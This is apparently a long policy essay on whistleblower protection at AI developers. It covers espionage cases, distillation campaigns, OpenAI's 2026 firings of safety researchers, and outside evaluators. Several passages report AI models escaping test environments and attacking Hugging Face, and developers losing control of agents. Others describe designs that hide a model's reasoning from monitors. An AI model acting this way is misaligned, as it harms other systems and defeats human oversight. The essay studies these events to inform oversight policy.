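These are serious reasons to limit who sees weights and training methods, but much weaker reasons to oppose whistleblower protection. In the example with 1,000 insiders, telling five officials would raise the chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.4% if the officials are as careful as the employees. The added risk would be larger if one badly protected office held reports from every developer.

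### Who makes the argument

Few people who warn about China argue against whistleblower laws. President Trump argues against AI regulation in general, saying that slowing down would let China win the race. The trade associations that opposed SB 53 worried that foreign adversaries would obtain the risk summaries that companies file with the state.

Senators including Adam Schiff have used competition with China as an argument against secretive government decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) notes that the stock price of a blacklisted Chinese AI lab roughly doubled afterwards. The senators feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without warning through a secret process.

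Grassley and Banks want companies to guard their secrets better. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) notes that their letters focus on insiders as well as hackers. The senators asked each company how it vets staff, how many people can access its model weights, how many of those people are Chinese nationals, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. Grassley is also the main sponsor of S. 1792, so he evidently does not think protecting whistleblowers helps China.

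The narrowing of SB 53 is still the clearest case of companies using secrecy as an argument against whistleblower protection. According to Sunny Gandhi, the companies warned about insiders revealing proprietary information, which is a general concern about trade secrets.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, more than 1,000 of them according to the later version of the indictment. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that they covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

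A Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer while he was still at Google, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company. His company told potential backers that it would copy and improve on Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office.

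In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

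On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low for what Ding had done.

Grassley and Banks had cited the jury's verdict in their letters four months before half of it was overturned. The case still proves that an insider can take valuable AI secrets and use them to promote a business in China. It gives little reason to weaken whistleblower protection, because Ding reported nothing and no whistleblower law or bill would have protected him. He kept uploading files for almost a year. A colleague who noticed that staff could send confidential documents to personal accounts could have reported that security lapse.

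### Copying a model by questioning it

Chinese companies have also copied American models without help from insiders. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

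American developers block users in China, so these companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They spread their questions over many premium accounts to stay under usage limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists possible signs of this, such as accounts that run nonstop or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open.

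The agencies concluded that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. If they are right, the largest known transfer of American AI capabilities to China happens through a service that developers sell to the public, and silencing employees would do nothing to stop it. American companies also distil each other's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output.

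Employees could help by reporting that a developer ignores obvious distillation because the accounts doing it bring in revenue. It is unclear whether S. 1792 would protect that report as one about weak security. The bill covers lapses that could let someone acquire an AI system by theft or other means, but a distiller gets an imitation of the system rather than a copy.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

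Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024, he gave his account of his dismissal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

He says he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, and he received a formal warning. He says someone from human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

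OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, of The Information, first reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a safety and security planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already said this publicly.

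He also says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he had already received a warning for the security memo. The company had other complaints, including that he had been unforthcoming during its investigation. He was about to earn his first equity, worth nearly $1 million. He says OpenAI still offered it to him if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused.

OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said in The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. According to CryptoSlate, she added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

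The two sides may not be talking about the same incident. The newspaper describes a hacker who read OpenAI's internal discussions in early 2023 and took details of its technology, though not the systems themselves. Executives told staff that April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was acting alone, not for another country, and saw no danger to national security. Aschenbrenner places the incident he describes a few weeks after his memo, when he was already an employee.

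No court has examined the dismissal, and nobody has published a record of what OpenAI said when it fired him. If, as he says, the company told him that the memo had played a part, he would have had a strong case under a contributing-factor test. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for the shared document alone.

In 2024, however, he had no obvious law to sue under, because a company can guard its secrets badly without breaking any law. Since January 2026, he could have used California's general statute if OpenAI had broken the security promises in its SB 53 framework. S. 1792 would help more, but it protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem. An outside director arguably does not work for the company, so the bill might protect the copies he gave to managers but not those he gave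 to the board. Congress could fix this by adding directors to the list.

### Later warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no new precautions.

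The reporters saw the emails, which are better evidence than a recollection. They show that people inside OpenAI had identified the weakness while there was still time to correct it. They do not prove that closer monitoring would have prevented the attack, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems.

Independent researchers also told the newspaper they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could expose the company's code and users' conversations. They said OpenAI disregarded them at first. Chinese intelligence could presumably have found the same bugs.

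The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that such complaints began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had warned leaders and the board that foreign governments could access OpenAI's technology fairly easily. One problem was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI answered that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. In August 2026, the month after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a person familiar with the change.

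Most of these people spoke anonymously, and they had good reason to, because neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects an employee who talks to a newspaper. Yet the public learned of the warnings only because some employees talked to newspapers.

### Suspicion of Chinese employees

Fear of espionage can also make it harder for some employees to report anything. Antena 3 cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than Americans did. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that several Trump administration officials consider it a security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals.

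If a Chinese engineer copies a test report to show her lawyer, her employer may suspect her of spying, whereas it would see another employee who did the same as disgruntled. If she holds a work visa, losing her job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. She therefore has more to fear from reporting a danger than an American colleague does, although she may know just as much about it.

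The first Trump administration's "China Initiative" produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin before the Biden administration ended it in 2022, according to The Wire China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that federal and California law bar OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality. A reasonable-belief test is useful here as well. An employee would meet it by reporting a colleague for uploading confidential files, but not by reporting him only for being Chinese.

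Other countries spy too. In October 2026, prosecutors accused an engineer who is a Saudi national of bugging an OpenAI conference room. According to The Indian Express, he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. His lawyer points out that prosecutors charged him with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

### Why S. 1792 covers weak security

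S. 1792 protects employees who report a security lapse even if nobody has stolen anything. This matters because developers have few duties to tell the government about weak security, and some reasons not to. Fixing weak security costs money and slows research, and admitting it may frighten customers and investors.

The letters from Grassley and Banks also depend on the companies' honesty. A company can decline to answer, or give a reassuring answer that is wrong. If S. 1792 were law, a company could not lawfully fire an engineer for revealing to Grassley's office that far more people had access to the weights than the company had admitted.

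The two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring feared that a model would get out of its test environment, not that someone would steal it. They would therefore have to rely on a different part of the bill, which protects reports that a company has failed to respond to a serious danger. They would have a stronger claim if they had repeated the warning after the executives answered.

### Paying for tips on smuggled chips

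Chinese developers need advanced chips as well as ideas, and US export controls restrict the sale of these chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these controls, depends heavily on information about shipments that smugglers disguise as sales to other countries. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have the bureau pay for such information.

The scheme copies the SEC's, with the same $1 million threshold and award of 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, PolicyRisk's summary of the House version. Foreign citizens could qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling runs through companies outside the United States. The bill would also set up an online portal for tips, ban retaliation against whistleblowers and let them sue over it.

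*Issue Brief*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, says the bureau's ability to enforce its rules is seriously lacking and that new fines should cover the scheme's cost. The Treasury's financial crime unit already pays for tips about sanctions, but according to the law firm site whistleblower.law, breaches of the main export control statute, passed in 2018, are not clearly covered by that programme.

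The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House version had cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House does not appear to have voted on either version by early December, and both lapse when this Congress ends in January. S. 1792 has made much less progress in the Senate. Senators seem to agree more easily on rewarding people who expose smugglers than on protecting people who criticise American AI companies.

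The allegations against Megaspeed show who might use such a scheme. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large customer of the American chipmaker Nvidia, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. People who worked at Megaspeed, its suppliers or its shippers might have been able to report much earlier where the chips were going.

But better tips would not have solved everything. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce, which says it followed proper procedure, blacklisted the company only on 23 November 2026. A whistleblower whose tip had started the investigation might have waited all that time with no fine and so no award. Whistleblowers also would not have earned awards for reporting sales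 that the government allowed. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped yet.

The bill could also cover employees of AI developers. If the Commerce Department again put export controls on a model, as it briefly did with Anthropic's in June 2026, an engineer who reported that her company was still giving prohibited users access would be reporting an export violation.

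### What a safety report needs and what a rival wants

Ding took chip designs and the software that runs a supercomputer because he wanted to build one. Officials who investigate a danger ask for different information. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Office of Representative Casar tried to establish what OpenAI knew and did. It published a letter asking the company for its logs and a full account of what had happened, including any negligence.

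| Information | Use in a safety report | Use to a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, and who saw them when | Central | Small, though they reveal what is possible |
| Timeline of an incident | Central | Very small |
| A safety promise the company broke | Central | None |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Lets an official check the finding | Small, but large for an attacker |
| Logs that include the model's reasoning | Often important | Some, as material for distillation |
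| Details of a security weakness | Central if security is the subject | Large, as a way in |
| Training method | Rarely needed, unless it caused the danger | Large |
| Model weights, chip designs and full code | Almost never needed | Very large |

Most reports need only material from the first three rows. For these reports the China argument is weak, because a Chinese developer learns almost nothing about building a model from the news that an American developer skipped a test.

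There is overlap in the other rows. Chinese companies have gone to great lengths to extract American models' step-by-step reasoning, so a log of how a model planned an attack contains the kind of text they want. But a report might include a few thousand tokens, while these companies have collected billions.

Sometimes a developer's method is itself the security problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, blamed escapes by the company's models partly on sloppy training that made them prone to such behaviour. An employee could report the behaviour without revealing any secret, but to explain the cause she would have to describe how OpenAI trains its models. The Information has reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model raised security concerns, and it is hard to warn about a technique without describing it.

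Whistleblowing can also conflict with defences against distillation, though less obviously. The three agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. An employee might discover that ordinary customers were getting altered answers too, and reasonably think the company was deceiving them. If she published how the system picks its targets, Chinese companies could learn to avoid it.

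An employee who reports weak security can usually begin with information that reveals no secrets, and tell an official which document explains the rest. This works only if the official has the power to demand the document and the expertise to understand it.

### Whether officials can keep the secrets

Nuclear workers have long given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission classified material and reports of security weaknesses, so a government office can handle such disclosures. Parts of the federal government already handle sensitive information from AI developers. Axios reports that leading developers have given Congress classified briefings. According to Lau and colleagues, an executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release, and told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified way of testing them. If companies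 can trust these agencies with an unreleased model, they have a weak case for withholding a test report about it.

Federal networks are not safe, however. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack those networks. An office that kept records of every developer's unfixed security weaknesses on an ordinary government network would be an obvious target. But leaving a weakness unreported does not hide it from a spy who is already inside the company. A report that leads a developer to fix a weakness is worth some risk that the report leaks first.

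Congress is less predictable than an agency in how it handles reports. S. 1792 protects reports to any member, and a member may decide to make one public. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records that named Chinese companies and the number of chips Commerce had approved for them. The release informed a public debate, but it also disclosed confidential commercial information. An engineer who gave a committee details of a security flaw would want assurance beforehand that it would not publish them. She could ask to meet with staff who hold security clearances, and describe the flaw instead of handing over documents.

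An official could reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive material at the company, so that no copy leaves the building. Nuclear inspectors stationed at power plants can do this because their agency has a right of access, but no federal agency has that right at an AI developer.

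## OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI punished them for pressing the company on safety and working with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. AI companies now promote outside evaluators as a check on their conduct, but American whistleblower law gives almost no protection to employees who talk to these evaluators.

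### From the METR inquiry to the dismissals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged developers to keep the chain of thought readable. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes how readability became a subject of dispute in the summer of 2026. Staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write less of it down.

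Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text with him.

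Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the investigators from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

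On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security investigators questioned the three researchers, among others. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

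OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people but did not name them, The Standard reported. On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to board members and the company's safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking to outside experts. They also asked for written rules on working with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to an excerpt quoted by thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry.

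### What each side says

OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had broken clear policies and that its decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the full statement. The table also includes both sides' comments to reporters, including those in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

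| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated breaches of policies on sensitive information | A pretext, with no written explanation | Which policies and what information |
| Contact with outsiders | The misconduct went beyond work with an evaluator | Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says it told him he spoke too much to safety organisations | What they told Greenblatt or METR |
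| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, but this was not the sole reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | What the deleted messages contained |
| The article about Astra | It investigated a leak | All three deny being the source, as does Greenblatt | Who the source was |
| An executive's email | No problem with Wang's access itself | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason for firing her | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |

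According to Financial Express, Wang said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. She said the inbox appeared alongside her own on her phone, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive at once and asked again for the company to remove her access. If her account is accurate, the incident is a weak reason to fire someone, but OpenAI has not said whether it accepts her version.

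Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak. Someone hiding a leak would turn on the setting that deleted them, but so would a careful person worried about losing her phone.

OpenAI's policies also may not have been as clear as the company says. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was making up its procedures as it went along. Korbak believed he was following its rules, and Balesni says he checked with his managers. OpenAI could answer this by producing a written policy that predates the conversations. It would also help to know what happened to the other employees its investigators questioned. If some of them had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would be more plausible.

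OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, since the design of a new model is one of its most valuable secrets. It also says it generally keeps employment matters private. But it could have sent the researchers a written explanation without publishing anything. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him which document he had wrongly shared.

### The executive dismissed in January

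In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that her objections had played no part. She denies the discrimination.

The timing is suspicious, but it proves little by itself. A colleague may have made a genuine complaint about her, and the timing may have been a coincidence. Her managers may also have pursued a genuine complaint more eagerly because she had become an obstacle to the launch. In the second case, the contributing-factor test would favour her unless OpenAI could show that it would have fired her for the discrimination alone.

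A court would examine whether the complaint came before her objection, who decided to investigate it, and how OpenAI had treated other managers facing similar accusations. OpenAI holds nearly all of the relevant records, so she might have to sue to see them. She would also need a law that covers what she reported. SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophe would probably not help, because a product that harms children one at a time falls outside its single-incident rule. California's general whistleblower statute would protect her only if she suspected a breach of law.

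### How the laws would apply

The researchers' warnings about unreadable models went mainly to people inside OpenAI. As far as is publicly known, none of the three took those concerns to a state attorney general or a member of Congress before losing their jobs. The table shows how four laws would apply to a warning like theirs, assuming that it is serious enough for SB 53 and S. 1792, that it involves a trade secret and so needs the 2016 immunity, and that EU law covers the person in the EU column.

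| Recipient | Known contact before the dismissals | SB 53 | S. 1792, if passed | 2016 trade secret immunity | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | All three say they raised concerns internally | Protected | Protected | Does not apply, and rarely needed | Protected if about a breach of EU law |
| State attorney general | None known | Protected | Probably protected | Applies to a confidential report of suspected lawbreaking | Not protected, though a report to an EU authority would be |
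| Congress | None known | Unclear | Protected | Applies on the same terms | Not protected |
| Outside evaluator | Korbak worked with METR, and he and Balesni spoke to Greenblatt | Not protected | Probably not protected | Does not apply | Probably not protected |
| Press | All three deny the leak about Astra | Not protected | Not protected | Does not apply | Protected only under strict conditions |

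None of this shows who is right about the dismissals, because an employee who makes a protected report can also break a legitimate rule, and a company can unfairly punish someone for a conversation that no law protects.

The internal warnings are the researchers' best starting point for a legal claim. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53, because their work dealt directly with the risk of losing control of models. It is less certain that Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, is covered. Even if they are covered, OpenAI could argue that a proposal for the whole industry to avoid certain designs contributed to a research debate and did not identify a specific and substantial danger. A warning that one named model was hiding its reasoning during dangerous tests would fit the statute better. A report that OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety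 framework would not need to identify such a danger.

METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, even though OpenAI chose it to investigate and assigned Korbak to help it. S. 1792 requires some recipients to be "working for the employer", which METR's staff may not be, since METR takes no payment from developers and presents itself as independent of them.

EU law would probably not protect staff in California, and it might not cover a design that the company had not yet released.

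The phone inspections could also discourage people from using channels that the law protects. Someone who had messaged a lawyer or the attorney general's office could reasonably fear unlocking her phone for company investigators. It is unclear whether the three could have refused without losing their jobs.

### Congress, California and the new rules on evaluators

The researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets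 of questions and requested answers by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline, and individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply by letter.

California has gone further, but over OpenAI's safety practices rather than the dismissals. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

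The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state with subpoena power cannot easily get the records, it has good reason to want employees as witnesses. Federal investigators may want witnesses too. The Standard cites a Washington Post report that the Federal Trade Commission had begun examining safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the scope was unclear.

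Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes Apollo's terms for talking to staff. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation.

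This gives staff a clearer rule than they had in September, but it is a bad one for whistleblowers. An employee who wanted to tell Apollo that her manager had concealed a test result would first have to let OpenAI know. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when an assessor already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who knows of a problem the assessor has never heard of. It is unclear whether OpenAI has given its staff the broader written rules that the October letter requested.

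Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule keeps rumours out of a technical report, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of an employee's account that Apollo cannot verify. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

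### What evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic has given METR wider access than OpenAI has. Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the internal design of models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted text.

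Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the restrictions exist because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company told its employees that architecture carries a particularly high risk of leaking. But the architecture can also be the source of the danger. Korbak and Balesni worried about designs that would make a model's reasoning unreadable. METR could test whether a finished model still writes out its reasoning, but without seeing the design, it might struggle to explain a change or predict that the next model will be worse.

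METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can remove. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says this project was separate from the new embedded programme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

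McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to replicate it and so increase the risk METR was studying. That is a serious argument, especially if the readers include rival developers in China, but it does not explain why the full version should be withheld from a government official with a security clearance.

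OpenAI has also made redactions. In October it disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had assessed its safety systems, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings. The public cannot judge how important they were. For the assessments announced in November, the rules vary:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the unredacted report.
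- Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, a narrower project than the one it had proposed.
- Goodfire will help researchers examine the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

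Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will also publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused, so that readers know which areas to be suspicious about. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the partnerships and that the industry has no standards for this work yet.

### Contracted access compared with whistleblowing

The evaluator METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much the company's progress had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR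 published its conclusion with the company's cooperation, whereas an employee who took the same two documents to California's attorney general would have risked her job. Officials would also have needed an expert to interpret the documents, and the public might have heard nothing.

That cooperation is also the arrangement's main weakness. The developer chooses the evaluator, negotiates the subject, controls how much time the evaluator gets and can decline to renew the agreement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, up from an original offer of two. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt later said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

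Employees can raise subjects that no contract mentions. The blogger thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee who sees a manager skip a promised test can report it. Two OpenAI employees also emailed warnings to executives before the Hugging Face attack. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned those emails when it answered an earlier letter in August.

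Whistleblowing is haphazard because it depends on someone noticing a problem, understanding it and being willing to risk a career. An evaluator with regular access under contract can look for problems that no employee has noticed and compare one model with the next, so evaluators are the better source on how dangerous a model is. Employees are more useful for finding out what managers have ignored or concealed, because a company is unlikely to invite an evaluator to look for it.

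Outside evaluations also depend on employees' willingness to talk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from each interview even if their contracts improve.

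Lawmakers could reduce this fear by protecting disclosures to evaluators to whom the developer has already given access. These evaluators are already bound to keep secrets, so this would expose less than protecting leaks to the press. Companies would still worry about people carrying knowledge from one organisation to another. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of leaking, though he denies it. A law could partly address that concern by protecting only reports about a danger or a broken safety promise, and by excluding technical details the evaluator does not need. Models whose reasoning people cannot read would remain a hard case, because an employee may have to describe a model's architecture to explain why it is dangerous, and Anthropic withholds architecture even from METR.
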